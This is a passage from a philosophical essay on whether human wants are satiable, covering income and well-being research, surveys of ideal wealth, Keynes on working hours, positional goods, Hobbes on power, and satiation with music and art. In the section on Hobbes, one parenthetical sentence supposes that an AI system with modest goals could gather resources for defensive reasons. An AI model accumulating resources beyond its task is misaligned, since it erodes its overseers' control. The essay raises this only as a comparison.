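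That can fit a logarithmic curve, though it may sound as if returns to money increase at the top. If low earners have $20,000 and middle earners $80,000, they are two doublings apart, and a gap in satisfaction three times as large would take six more doublings, to about $5 million a year. Someone on the Forbes list could have that income, but an ordinary millionaire could not. So the result for the millionaires, if it is typical, suggests that the curve is steeper than logarithmic or that something besides money makes these people more satisfied. Killingsworth published the study himself. Nobody asked the wealthy groups about their moment-to-moment feelings, so the evidence on feelings at that level of wealth is indirect.

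*Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites analyses of the American Time Use Survey and a large German household panel that found no relation between income and daily feelings. *Economic development and emotional well-being* (2026) suggests that poor measurement partly explains weaker results in the past. It followed 33 European countries over time, using several questions with graded answers instead of single crude ones, and found that emotional well-being was higher when and where national income was higher. It makes no claim about causes, and national averages reveal little about whether emotional well-being has reached a plateau among the richest people in those countries.

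### Getting used to being richer

One reason to expect a plateau is adaptation, the tendency of feelings to return towards their old level as people get used to new circumstances. Kahneman and Deaton thought the pleasure of a raise is likely to be temporary, so they distinguished getting a raise from having long had a higher income. Their data compared people with different long-established incomes, so it could not show that someone whose income rose from $100,000 to $150,000 would feel no pleasure.

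If people adapted completely to extra income above some level, those who had been richer for years would be no better off than anyone else above it. Life evaluation mostly keeps rising with income, so adaptation is probably incomplete. Adaptation is weak evidence for satiability anyway, because it can stop well-being from rising while people continue to want more money. A person who enjoys each raise for six months and then feels as she did before has a reason to want another, so her demand for money may have no limit even though her welfare does.

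### Causes, scales and averages

None of these researchers assigned people their incomes, so the association could arise partly because cheerful or healthy people earn more, or because people who build fortunes have unusual temperaments to begin with. Killingsworth adjusted for age, gender, marriage and education, and most of the association remained. He also found that people's sense of control over their lives could account statistically for 74% of the association. This could be because money gives people more control, which improves their feelings, or because people who feel in control do better at work. Studies of lottery winners avoid much of this problem because chance decides who gets the money, but few people win enough to show what happens at the top of the income range.

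Answer scales create another difficulty, because a logarithmic line can't continue forever on a scale that stops at 100. But at 1.2 points per doubling, someone 30 points short of the top would need 25 doublings to reach it, or an income about 33 million times as large. A more serious problem is that equal steps on the scale may not represent equal changes in well-being. Suppose that R is income as a multiple of the lowest income in a country, that people's answers follow ln(R), and that their actual well-being is 1 − 1/R. Both rise with income, so they rank people in the same order. But between R = 10 and R = 100, the answers double from 2.3 to 4.6, while actual well-being rises only from 0.90 to 0.99 and can never exceed 1. Stevenson and Wolfers acknowledge that even inferring diminishing marginal well-being requires assumptions about what the steps on the scale mean. Inferring that well-being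 is unbounded requires stronger assumptions.

Averages can mislead too, as the joint reanalysis had already shown. Average well-being could rise smoothly with the logarithm of income even if every person were satiable. Suppose each person's well-being is min(R, c), where R is their income and c is their own satiation point. Suppose also that the share of people with satiation points above any R of at least 1 is 1/R, so half the population is above 2 and a hundredth is above 100. If everyone had the same income R, average well-being would be 1 + ln(R). It would go up by 0.69 with each doubling of income, although at R = 100 only one person in a hundred would still be gaining. The resources needed to satisfy everyone would then depend almost entirely on a few people with very high satiation points.

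Nobody has shown that real people are like this, but they do differ a lot. In Killingsworth's data, feelings rose with income more than four times as steeply among participants who considered money important (one standard deviation above the average) as among those who did not (one standard deviation below). He recorded each person's income only once, so his data can't show whether any individual would stop benefiting from more money at some point.

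### Asking people how much is enough

Asking each person how much money they want avoids the problem of averages. Bain and Bongiorno asked 7,860 people, in 42 samples across six continents, to imagine their absolutely ideal life and say how much money they would want in it (*Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, 2022). Participants answered by choosing a prize in an imaginary lottery, from $10,000 to $100 billion. Bain points out in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that the top prize would have made its winner the richest person in the world at the time.

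Fewer than a quarter of the participants chose the top prize. In 86% of countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in some countries most chose $1 million or less. (The 86% may be a share of samples rather than countries, since 36 of the 42 samples is 86% and no whole number of the 33 countries is.) Quartz's *How much money would you need to live your ideal life?* repeats the paper's calculation that, for a 38-year-old who expects to live to 78, $1 million is $25,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million is $250,000 a year.

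The share who wanted as much as they could get ranged from 8% to 39% between countries and was unrelated to the country's economic development. These people tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence. They were more common in countries that were more collectivist and more accepting of differences in power. But Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* mentions China as an exception, since few people there had unlimited wants. Even the lowest share matters for humanity's total demand, because a small minority with unlimited wants could use up any amount.

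The question was hypothetical, so participants gave up no real money by choosing a modest prize. Some may have wanted to appear modest, or worried that enormous wealth would bring trouble. The question also asked about an ideal life rather than what people would accept. Someone who thinks $10 million is enough might still take $11 million if it were offered, so her answer does not refute the textbook assumption of non-satiation. Bain says an economist who edits a journal told him very few economists believe in literal non-satiation. The question also left out whatever people value beyond their own lives.

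The most serious objection seems to be that people may fail to imagine what they could do with a very large sum. Hardly anyone has thought about how to spend $100 billion, and some of the best uses may not exist yet, such as treatments that would add decades of healthy life. The income studies give this objection some support. If the logarithmic relation continued all the way up, an increase from $250,000 a year to the $2.5 billion a year from the top prize would add about 16 points on the 100-point scale, over three times the difference in score between $15,000 and $250,000. Either the relation breaks down well before that level or most participants underestimated what the money would do for them, and no survey comes close to settling which.

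A sum that seems enough today may not seem enough to someone who has it. The economist Richard Easterlin argued that wants rise with income, using an American survey run between 1975 and 1991. It asked people which of ten goods, including a second car and a vacation home, they had and which they wanted. He concluded that people on average keep wanting about two more of the goods than they own. Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the survey with all 11,865 participants, whereas Easterlin had used selected groups. About a third had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants.

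That weakens Easterlin's case, but a list of ten goods has the same defect as a yes-or-no question about happiness. Once someone owns all ten, the list can't record anything else she wants. Bain replies that only about half the participants said they wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average, and those questions have no such limit. He also reports that the proportion wanting wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s. If people's wants can change that much in two decades, it is hard to treat the sums they name now as permanent satiation points.

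Even a perfect curve of well-being against income would combine the effects of everything people buy, along with any satisfaction they get from being richer than others. Two people could have identical curves when one spends all her extra income on medical care and the other spends it on paintings, so the curve would not show which of their wants were still unfilled. A plateau would also not show that someone had run out of things worth doing. The number theorist with her books and her warm room might be no happier on $400,000 a year than on $80,000 and still have mathematics worth doing.

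## Status, security and other wants without a fixed level

People who never stop trying to get more may want not beauty, knowledge or comfort but to be ahead of other people, or safe from them. How much they need for either depends on what others have, so no fixed amount is enough. This is the main alternative to premise 2 as an explanation of endless wanting. For example, a collector who never has enough paintings may care more about outdoing other collectors than about the paintings.

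### Keynes's two kinds of need

The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the classic statement of this view in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He divided human needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which they feel only if satisfying them makes them superior to others. He thought relative needs may be insatiable, because they rise with the general level. But he expected people to satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon, in the sense that they would rather spend their remaining energy on "non-economic purposes".

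Keynes predicted that by about 2030 the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high as in 1930, provided there were no important wars and no large increase in population. The struggle for subsistence would then be over, or nearly over. He suggested sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts, or a fifteen-hour week, because he thought people with such a long habit of striving would be discontented with nothing to do. He expected this much work to satisfy most of them. He looked forward to a time when people would regard the love of money for its own sake, rather than for the enjoyment it makes possible, as a kind of mental illness. But he thought they would have to put up with avarice for at least another century, because it helps to accumulate capital.

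He also remarked that it will remain reasonable to pursue wealth for others after it is no longer reasonable to do so for oneself. This exception is larger than he made it sound. Like the hedonistic utilitarian with modest tastes, someone who has all she needs may want ever more resources for other people's sake, which has nothing to do with feeling superior.

### What happened to working hours

Keynes underestimated growth. Pecchi and Piga, in *Revisiting Keynes*, cite the economist Fabrizio Zilibotti's estimate that incomes grew by 2.9% a year over half a century. At that rate, living standards would rise 17-fold in a hundred years. Keynes's upper estimate was an eightfold rise, which requires only 2.1% a year.

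Working hours fell much less than Keynes expected. According to Our World in Data (2024), the average worker in rich countries worked 2,700 to 3,500 hours a year in the late nineteenth century and now works about half as much, or 25 to 35 hours a week. Much of this decline came before Keynes wrote. Pecchi and Piga report that hours per worker fell by almost 30% between 1870 and 1930, and that the decline slowed after the Second World War, particularly in the United States.

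Gethin and Saez (2026), in *How Much Does the World Work?*, used labour surveys from 160 countries and found no evidence that people of prime working age work less as countries develop. Americans aged 20 to 59, including those without jobs, averaged about 30 hours a week in 1900, about the same as today. Men now work fewer hours and women do more paid work, and in many regions these changes cancel out. Gethin and Saez leave out unpaid cooking, cleaning and childcare, so part of this stability may come from women moving from those tasks into work that is counted. Hours did fall among the young and the old, which Gethin and Saez attribute to schools and public pensions rather than to higher incomes.

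WID.world's *Past and future trajectories for labour hours, productivity, gender inequality* (2025) is more favourable to Keynes. It estimates that working hours fell by 34% worldwide between 1800 and 2025, and that people took 35 to 40% of the rise in productivity as leisure. Hourly productivity rose about 23-fold over the same period, and the percentage seems to mean only that people working the hours of 1800 at today's productivity would produce about 50% more than they do now. It therefore doesn't seem to show a strong preference for leisure.

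Suppose someone wants a fixed quantity of goods and works 48 hours a week to get it. If her hourly pay rises eightfold, she can cut her week to 6 hours. But if the value of goods to her is the logarithm of their quantity, she has no reason to cut her hours. Once she has eight times the goods, one more unit is worth an eighth as much to her, but an hour of work buys eight times as many units. Since pay has multiplied many times while hours have halved at most, logarithmic value fits the history much better than a low cap on wants does.

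This reasoning assumes that people choose their hours and that work is as unpleasant as it used to be, and both assumptions are doubtful. Gethin and Saez think labour law, paid leave and retirement systems largely determine how much people work, and WID.world attributes much of the fall in hours to trade unions. Work has also become more pleasant. The Roots of Progress cites the economist Robert Gordon's estimate that 47% of American jobs in 1910 were "disagreeable", compared with 3% in 2009. In *Revisiting Keynes*, Richard Freeman argues that many people would want to work more than fifteen hours a week for reasons other than money, and mentions that roughly half of American workers have dated someone from their office. So people may work long hours even when they want few additional goods.

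Rivalry is another possible reason. Bowles and Park (2005), in *Emulation, Inequality, and Work Hours*, tested the economist Thorstein Veblen's idea that people spend in order to live more like the rich. In their simplest model, a person gets value only from what she consumes above some fraction v of what a richer group consumes. Her best choice of weekly hours is then

h = 1/d + v × (c/w),

where d measures how unpleasant an hour of work is, c is the richer group's consumption and w is her hourly pay. Suppose that 1/d is 30 hours, that v is 0.1, and that the rich consume as much as she could earn in 150 hours. She works 45 hours, 15 of them because of the comparison. If everyone becomes ten times richer, c/w stays the same and she still works 45 hours. If only the rich get richer, and their consumption doubles, she works 60.

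As Bowles and Park expected, people in ten rich countries between 1963 and 1998 worked about 3.4% more hours when the gap between high and middle earnings was one standard deviation larger. Taken literally, their estimate means that inequality accounted for 59% of the difference in hours between the United States and Sweden in 1992. But greater inequality also makes promotion more rewarding, which could make people work harder even if they never thought about the rich. The relation also may not hold everywhere, since greater inequality went with shorter hours in Australia between 1995 and 2011.

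### Goods that growth cannot multiply

Fred Hirsch, in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), explained why some wants would remain however much the economy grew. He called goods positional if they are scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense, or if they get worse as more people use them. Examples are a house in unspoilt countryside, a senior job, and a degree that helps someone get a job because other applicants lack it. If all the applicants get the degree, it no longer gives any of them an advantage over the others.

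Suppose a lake has room for ten cottages and a hundred families want one. If every family's income doubles, they can all bid twice as much, and the same ten families get the cottages. Economic growth could pay for better cottages but not more shoreline. Rank is even more strictly limited, because a hundred families will always have one richest family and one poorest.

Positional wants therefore give the four-step argument less support than they seem to. Each family would gain rank by having more resources, so the want looks insatiable from its point of view. But if every family became ten times richer, none would gain rank. If rank were the only thing people never got enough of, increasing humanity's total resources a millionfold would not satisfy that want any better.

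In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tried to measure how much people care about their position relative to others. They asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between pairs of imaginary worlds with the same prices. In one pair, the respondent either earned $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, or earned $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half preferred the first world, giving up half their purchasing power to be ahead. Respondents cared least about position for vacation time, where they chose between having two weeks while others had one and having four weeks while others had eight. They cared most about it for physical attractiveness and praise from a supervisor. Hemenway told Harvard Magazine that he would expect people to judge visible things such as cars by comparison, but not things like clothespins.

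Later surveys found a similar ordering with weaker contrasts. *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2005) found that people in Costa Rica cared about relative amounts even for vacations and insurance, and about absolute amounts even for cars and houses. *Do You Enjoy Having More Than Others?* (Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, 2007) found that income and cars were highly positional in a representative Swedish sample, while leisure may not have been positional at all.

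All of these choices were hypothetical. They show that people would give up something for rank, but not that they would do so without limit. Rank also has a maximum. Someone who has the best car in town can't rank any higher, and needs a better car only if a neighbour buys one.

In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who both want the biggest yacht in the world. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds a 210-metre one, the first has to add another 20 metres, and no amount of economic growth can satisfy both. This contest uses up steel and labour. If they instead bid against each other for an old painting, the winner's money goes to the seller, and the contest uses up very few resources, however high the price.

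Bostrom thinks that people have used most of their increased productivity for consumption, much of it positional, so that "greed has triumphed over sloth". His book *Deep Utopia* (2024), about a future in which technology has solved life's practical problems, does not assume that everyone's wants would be satisfied. In the interview, he points out that people could have unlimited appetites and still do no paid work, because AI systems would do almost every job better and more cheaply. People could then be as competitive as ever without working long hours.

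The book also mentions a desire for improvement in itself, which Goodreads' *Deep Utopia Quotes* gives as the desire "that tomorrow we have more than we have today". A person with this desire compares what she has with what she had before. How much she needs to satisfy it depends on how much improvement she insists on. If she is content for each gain to be half the size of the last, she can improve forever on a finite total. If she insists on 1% more every year, after a thousand years she will need about 21,000 times what she started with.

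### Power after power

Thomas Hobbes described another want that depends on rivals, but is driven by a need for security. In *Leviathan* (1651) he attributed to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death". He argued that even someone who would be content with moderate power has to acquire more, because otherwise she cannot be sure of keeping what she has. He therefore did not think the desire always came from greed or the hope of more intense pleasure.

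Hobbes added that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires, and that others, who would gladly live within modest bounds, cannot survive for long if they only defend themselves. A few people with insatiable wants can therefore make everyone around them act as if theirs were insatiable too. The minority in Bain and Bongiorno's survey who wanted as much money as they could get would be enough to have this effect if they were also willing to take it by force.

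A small calculation shows how the ceiling on this want depends on rivals. Suppose each of two neighbours wants 10 units of defence plus a fraction k of whatever the other has. If k is 0.5, both are satisfied at 20 units. If k is 0.9, both are satisfied at 100. If k is 1 or more, no amount satisfies both of them, and each purchase gives the other a reason to buy more. Their tastes for food, comfort and art have no effect on the answer. (An AI system with modest goals could have the same defensive reason to gather resources.)

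People want this kind of power for protection, so removing the threat removes the want. Hobbes's remedy was a ruler strong enough to protect people from one another. With reliable courts and police, the two neighbours might each need 1 unit of defence instead of 100. What they spend on arms is therefore not evidence of how much they need for a good life.

But Hobbes thought fear explained only some desires. He held that happiness consists in moving continually from one desire to the next, and he denied that any final good could leave a person with nothing more to want. On this view, people would keep forming new desires even if a ruler made them safe.

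### Art and learning as competition

Veblen applied the argument about rivalry to beauty as well. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), he thought that what people take for a sense of beauty is partly a sense of expense. He compared a hand-made silver spoon costing 10 to 20 dollars with a machine-made aluminium one costing 10 to 20 cents, which may work just as well. The owner of the silver spoon would say that she paid for its beauty, but Veblen claimed that her pleasure in looking at it would fall by 80 or 90% if it turned out to be a clever imitation of hand-made work. He gave a similar account of Greek and Latin, which took years to learn and had little practical use, so knowing them proved that a person had enough money to waste time.

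The percentages were Veblen's guess, and his example does not show that the owner cares about status. People care about where things come from for reasons other than price. Someone who learns that a letter from her grandfather is a forgery, for example, may lose most of her pleasure in it, even if she never meant to show it to anyone.

Pierre Bourdieu supported the argument with survey data in *Distinction* (1979). His surveys of more than 1,200 people in France in the 1960s showed that taste in music and painting closely followed education and social class. Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* appealed mainly to the highly educated, while Strauss's *Blue Danube* was a popular favourite. Bourdieu argued that people use taste to set themselves apart from those below them. But we would see the same pattern if education helped people hear more in Bach, so we can't tell from the pattern alone which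 is happening.

Rivalry for rank is easier to see in research. The sociologist Robert Merton showed in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957) how often scientists have fought over who made a discovery first, as Newton and Leibniz did over calculus. Priority is positional because only one person, or a few working together, can be the first to prove a theorem. Any number of people can understand the theorem, so understanding is not positional, although the same mathematician may want both.

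One way to separate the motives is to ask whether people would still want something if nobody else ever knew they had it. At least some would. Emily Dickinson wrote nearly 1,800 poems and published only about ten. The physicist Henry Cavendish left important discoveries about electricity unpublished, and others had to rediscover them after his death. These cases show that serious work can go on without an audience, but not how common this is, since both people were unusual and Dickinson may have hoped for readers later. Private enjoyment is much more common. Most people who listen to music alone gain no status from it, except perhaps when they talk about it later.

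Heffetz (2011), in *A Test of Conspicuous Consumption*, tested the role of status more systematically, across spending in general. He asked Americans how soon they would notice that a new acquaintance spent more than average on each of 31 kinds of goods and services. If people buy things partly to impress others, spending on the more visible ones should rise faster with income. It did, and visibility accounted for up to a third of the differences in income elasticity between categories. So status may be part of the reason that some Engel curves keep climbing, but most of the variation has other causes. Because Heffetz compared broad categories of spending, his results cannot show how much of one person's interest in opera, for example, comes from wanting to be seen there.

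Solnick and Hemenway's method could get closer to an answer for art and learning. Researchers could ask people to choose between a world where they understand a little mathematics and everyone else understands less, and one where they understand twice as much and everyone else understands four times as much. Someone who mainly wants to understand should choose the second, and might be glad of neighbours who could explain things to her, while someone who wants to be the cleverest should choose the first. Hemenway told Harvard Magazine that people seem to prefer being smarter than others to everyone's being smarter. But intelligence also helps people win jobs and university places, so a person could want an advantage in it without caring how many others understand mathematics.

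## Aesthetic value: whether beauty and art can satisfy us fully

Many people keep listening to music alone for most of their lives. If status does not explain this, something about the music presumably does, and the aesthetic half of premise 2 depends on whether people can use it up. Philosophers have mostly argued that beauty keeps people interested, but psychologists have shown that it is quite easy to make people tire of a favourite song.

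### Why people linger over beautiful things

Immanuel Kant argued in his *Critique of Judgment* (1790) that people dwell on a beautiful thing because contemplating it "strengthens and reproduces itself". He thought beauty engages the imagination and understanding without posing a particular question to answer. Someone enjoying how a flower looks has no task to complete, unlike someone who wants to know its species and can stop looking once she does. Kant distinguished this from the way a charming detail can hold attention while the mind stays passive.

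This argument explains why contemplation has no built-in end, but it covers only a single viewing. People do eventually walk away from the flower, and the argument does not show whether they would get as much from it on the hundredth visit. It also gives no reason to want more resources, since one flower is enough for contemplation.

The nineteenth-century philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer thought that beauty gives people a rest from wanting. Nehamas (2001), in *A Promise of Happiness*, quotes Schopenhauer's description of this rest as the painless state that Epicurus considered the highest good. On this view, beauty satisfies people completely, but only for a moment, and then their ordinary wants return.

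Nehamas agrees with Plato that beauty arouses desire. He compares finding a work beautiful to enjoying a first meeting with someone, which makes you want to know the person better. He thinks that calling a work beautiful likewise expresses a hope that there is more to discover in it. Once you feel that there is nothing new left to discover, its beauty fades for you.

If Nehamas is right, nobody is satiated with a thing while she still finds it beautiful. But his account makes this true almost by definition, because a painting that has given someone all she wants no longer counts as beautiful to her. Any painting could still reach that point, and some could reach it quickly. Nehamas also accepts that the sense that a beautiful thing has more to offer can be wrong, so a person may want to spend years on a novel that has little left to give her. Following a suggestion from the philosopher Richard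 Rorty, he allows that some beautiful things may quiet desire, as Schopenhauer thought, and others may arouse it, as Plato thought. This seems right, since a quiet lake may leave someone wanting nothing for a while, whereas a difficult novel may make her want to reread it immediately.

In *On Beauty and Being Just*, Scarry (1998) argues that beauty leads people to produce more of it. The young Leonardo da Vinci repeatedly copied a face drawn by Verrocchio. When Dante finished a sonnet about Beatrice, he wanted to write another, and then to explain the sonnets in prose. Scarry counts even staring as a kind of copying, since a person who stares at a bird makes the sight of it last from one second to the next.

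The blog post *On Beauty and Being Wrong* (Ideas of Imperfection, 2005) objects that Scarry treats any desire for repetition as a desire for replication. People want most pleasures to continue, but wanting to stay in a warm bath doesn't make bathing an open-ended value. So staring at the bird is evidence only that it is pleasant to look at. Dante's second sonnet is better evidence for Scarry because it is a new object, but few people who admire a sunset make anything more than a photograph.

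Scarry also thinks that attention to one beautiful thing usually sharpens a person's eye for the next, and she denies that early favourites can fill up a fixed amount of space in the brain. If she is right, a listener might get more from her tenth string quartet than from her first, at least for a while, and marginal value would rise before it fell. Her evidence is mostly her own experience, such as realising on a balcony that she had been wrong to dismiss palm trees. Even if mental space is not fixed, people have limited time to spend on beautiful things.

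### What Mill's higher pleasures imply

John Stuart Mill came closest to stating the aesthetic part of premise 2 outright. He wrote in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that a cultivated mind finds "sources of inexhaustible interest" in nature, art, poetry and history. Most of these cost very little to enjoy, so his claim does not support premise 3.

Mill's theory of higher pleasures, in the same chapter, does not address whether more poetry is always better than less, although it can easily seem to support the premise as well. He held that one pleasure is higher than another if people who know both would not give it up for any quantity of the other that they are capable of enjoying. This test compares poetry with other pleasures, such as food.

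Suppose that food can never give a person more than 1 unit of pleasure, while each book of poems gives her 0.2 units, up to a maximum of 2. After ten books she would not trade poetry for any amount of food, so poetry passes Mill's test, but an eleventh book would add nothing. One could also believe that poetry is no better than a board game and that both are inexhaustible.

Mill was less confident about inexhaustible interest when he was young. In *Autobiography* (1873) he describes the depression that began when he was 20, during which music lost its effect on him. As he recovered, he took great pleasure in the melodies of Carl Maria von Weber's opera *Oberon*. But they helped him less than they might have, because he thought that such pleasure fades with familiarity and needs either breaks or constant novelty to revive it. He then began to worry that composers would run out of beautiful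 combinations of notes. He reasoned that an octave has only a few notes and only a small proportion of their combinations are beautiful, so earlier composers must already have found most of them and there could be no long succession of future Mozarts and Webers.

Looking back, Mill compared himself to the philosophers in *Gulliver's Travels* who feared that the sun would burn out. But his worry about getting tired of a tune from *Oberon* is quite different from his worry that everyone would run out of music.

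### How liking changes with repetition

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne gave the best-known account of how people tire of a work. He thought liking follows an inverted U as novelty and complexity increase, so people are bored by music that is too simple or familiar, dislike music that is too strange or complicated, and prefer something in between. *Harmonic Structure Predicts the Enjoyment of Uplifting Trance Music* quotes his prediction that repetition gradually makes a novel, complex stimulus more pleasant, up to a peak, after which people become indifferent to it.

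A made-up formula shows what this implies. Suppose a piece has complexity c, seems 0.1 units less complex after each hearing, and is liked at a level of 10 − (c − 0.1n − 5)² after n hearings. Liking for a simple tune with c = 5 starts at its peak of 10 and falls to 1 after 30 hearings. Liking for a more complex piece with c = 8 starts at 1, reaches 10 after 30 hearings, and returns to 1 after 60. In this model, listeners eventually tire of every piece, but they take longer to tire of more complex ones.

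Other psychologists have emphasised the mere exposure effect, which Robert Zajonc described in 1968. According to *Neural Correlates of Familiarity in Music Listening*, this is the tendency to like someone or something more with each encounter. Berlyne's curve also rises at first, so the disagreement is about whether and when liking starts to fall.

Madison and Schiölde (2017), in *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, tested whether people like music less after hearing it many times. They gave 15 adults recordings of 40 unfamiliar instrumental excerpts in popular styles, each 38 to 75 seconds long. Eight musicians had helped sort the excerpts into four levels of complexity. The participants heard each excerpt 28 times over about four weeks, mostly while doing chores, eating or driving, and rated it at the 1st, 10th, 19th and 28th hearings.

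Average liking rose throughout, by about the same amount at every level of complexity. Four people liked the music slightly less towards the end, almost entirely for the simpler pieces, but none of these declines was statistically significant. Madison and Schiölde point out that earlier studies in which liking fell had used less natural conditions, such as artificial tone sequences or the same short piece many times in one session. They cite an experiment by Szpunar and colleagues in which liking kept rising through 32 hearings when the music was in the background, but had fallen after 32 hearings when people listened closely.

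This is good evidence that people don't tire of ordinary music as quickly as Berlyne's curve might suggest. But 28 hearings of a 75-second excerpt add up to only 35 minutes, and nobody knows how listeners would feel after 2,800. The participants were also keen enough on music to listen for 40 minutes a day, and the researchers chose the excerpts from their own record collections.

Repetition can spoil a song. Galak, Redden and Kruger (2009), in *Variety Amnesia*, had people listen to the chorus of a favourite song 20 times, enough to make them sick of it. Three weeks later, the participants had regained surprisingly little of their enjoyment. Scientific American's *Mixing memory with reality can bring pleasure to the routine* reports that those who recalled other songs they had heard in the meantime regained significantly more, even though the researchers gave them no new music.

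By comparison, Leonard Epstein and his colleagues found that people who ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks did not tire of it. The comparison isn't fair, because 20 choruses in one session is far more concentrated exposure than one dinner a week. Still, it suggests that satiation with a particular song can outlast satiation with a particular dish, the opposite of what premise 2 might lead one to expect.

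How much people prefer variety depends heavily on how fast they consume things. *Is variety the spice of life?* (Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein, 2011) reports three experiments in which people who consumed things continuously preferred variety to repeating a single item, even one they liked better. When the pace was slow enough for them to recover from satiation, they preferred to repeat their favourite. Mill's two remedies for a tune we have tired of, breaks and novelty, both have some experimental support.

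*The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline* (Galak and Redden, 2018) reviews this research and sorts the causes of declining enjoyment into physiological feedback, changes in perception, and people's reflections on what they have consumed. This suggests a limited defence of the contrast between food and art. Variety can keep a person eating too, but eventually her body stops her. A song does not fill her stomach, and though she can get tired of listening, this seems to be a limit on attention that rest removes.

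Reflection affects enjoyment of both food and art. People feel more or less full depending on how long they think it has been since their last meal, according to ISSEP's *Bored?*. In more recent experiments, Kim (2023) found that the way people divide up their consumption changes how fast their enjoyment declines, because it changes how much they believe they have consumed. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* finds that enjoyment falls quickly with repetition for some people, steadily for others, and hardly at all for a third group.

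### A work, a style and a whole art

Suppose a listener loves Mozart's Clarinet Quintet, plays it ten times in a weekend, and cannot bear to hear it again. This shows only that she has had enough for now. To show that she had exhausted the work, she would have to return to it after months of other music, perhaps with a different recording or after learning to play the clarinet, and still gain nothing.

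Even if she did exhaust it, she would still have the rest of Mozart. Recordings of all his music last roughly 200 hours, so at an hour a day she could hear everything once in under seven months. Hearing each piece 28 times, as the participants in the four-week experiment did, would take her about 15 years. She might well stop sooner because too much of it had begun to sound alike.

A listener can become satiated with a style even if every piece she hears is new to her. Suppose the first piece she hears in a style is worth 10 to her and each later one is worth 90% of the one before. The style's total value to her can then never exceed 100, no matter how many pieces she hears. If each new piece were worth the full 10, the total would have no limit, even though she would still tire of each one with repetition. Experiments in which people hear one song repeatedly cannot distinguish these cases,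 because they do not measure how much value falls from one new piece to the next.

Brown and Feinberg (2004), in *How Variety Alters Experience*, offer a little evidence on how works affect one another. They reanalysed an experiment in which people chose one song from a set of three or six to hear 20 times. People liked the same song more when they had chosen it from the larger set. If this is typical, access to more music lets people enjoy each piece for longer, so the value of a single work depends partly on how much other art is available.

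A listener who is bored with Mozart can move on to jazz, Indian classical music or anything else. Streaming services offer more than 100 million tracks, which would take more than 5 million hours to play at three minutes each. A person who listens for two hours a day for 60 years hears about 44,000 hours of music, so even if only one track in a hundred is worth her time, she has more than a lifetime's supply. Mill therefore had no need to worry about running out of music within an ordinary life, though a life of many thousands of years might be different.

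However, she could lose her taste for music altogether, even with millions of good recordings still unheard. This is roughly what happened to Mill during his depression, but he lost his pleasure in everything else at the same time and later regained it, so the cause was illness rather than satiation. Showing that people can be satiated with a whole art would require following healthy listeners for decades, and the experiments described here lasted a few weeks at most.

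### Appreciating, making and owning

When the listener is only appreciating music, her hours of attention limit how much she can enjoy, and other people's enjoyment takes nothing away from hers. Nehamas thinks that people who love a work usually want others to love it too. This is very unlike wanting the biggest yacht, which requires everyone else to have a smaller one. Nehamas quotes the critic Dave Hickey, who read Gustave Flaubert's story *A Simple Heart* at 15 and immediately began calling his friends so that they could read it and talk about it.

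Artists may exhaust a form sooner than their audience does. A reader can enjoy a sonnet that closely resembles a hundred others, but a poet who notices that her new sonnet repeats her old ones has a good reason to stop. Gioachino Rossini wrote his last opera at 37 and lived for almost another 40 years, while audiences went on enjoying his operas. He still composed some other music, so he had finished only with opera. His health and comfortable income may also have contributed to his decision. Giuseppe Verdi, by contrast, was still writing operas in his late seventies.

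Making art can also renew other people's interest in it. When a composer invents a style, listeners who were bored with the old ones have something new to hear. Scarry's examples of Leonardo and Dante are most persuasive as illustrations of this, since their work gave other people new things to look at, read and imitate for centuries.

Of these activities, owning fits premise 3 best, but aesthetic interest explains it least well. Scarry imagines someone who wants all the Gallé vases (ornate French art glass) in the world on his own windowsills. If he had a thousand of them and spent an hour a day looking, he could give each one 3.6 seconds. Ten vases and a museum ticket would give him nearly as good a chance to look. Scarry treats the collector's greed as a miseducated version of a generous impulse, like the one Marcel Proust's narrator feels when he sees a girl selling milk at a railway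 station and wishes he could stay at her side.

She may be too kind to the collector, whose motive could be rivalry. But some reasons for owning art are aesthetic. A person who lives with a painting can see it in every light, and a violinist needs a violin. Because these reasons apply to a few objects that someone uses often, they support owning some art but not an ever-growing amount. So even if Jevons was right about "articles of taste", people's wish to acquire them is weak evidence of how much beauty they want to experience.

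### People who are content with little art

Many people seem satisfied with a few favourite songs and the occasional film. Tastes also appear to settle with age. Morris Holbrook and Robert Schindler (1989) played old hits to people of different ages and found that listeners tended to prefer songs that were popular when they were about 24. If aesthetic value were open-ended for everyone, it would be odd for so many people to stop exploring.

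But a 60-year-old who still loves the songs of her twenties is hardly satiated with them. Her wish for new songs has weakened, and she may have stopped looking for them because she had a job and children, or because the old songs remind her of being young. Mill thought that most people lose their capacity for nobler feelings when their work and company give them no chance to exercise it. On his account, people lose interest in art through disuse rather than satiation.

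If every contented person counts as insufficiently cultivated, as this reply allows, no amount of contentment could be evidence against Mill. He would need to show that people regain their interest when they get more time and better access to art, for example after they retire.

Exposure does seem to help people enjoy music they would otherwise find dull or unpleasant. *Atonal Music*, a review of research on music without a home key, argues that repeated listening lets people form expectations about a piece and eventually about the whole style, and that they like the music more as they do. In Madison and Schiölde's experiment, the best predictor of how much people liked an excerpt was whether they already listened to similar music. This resembles Maslow's idea of a need that grows as people meet it.

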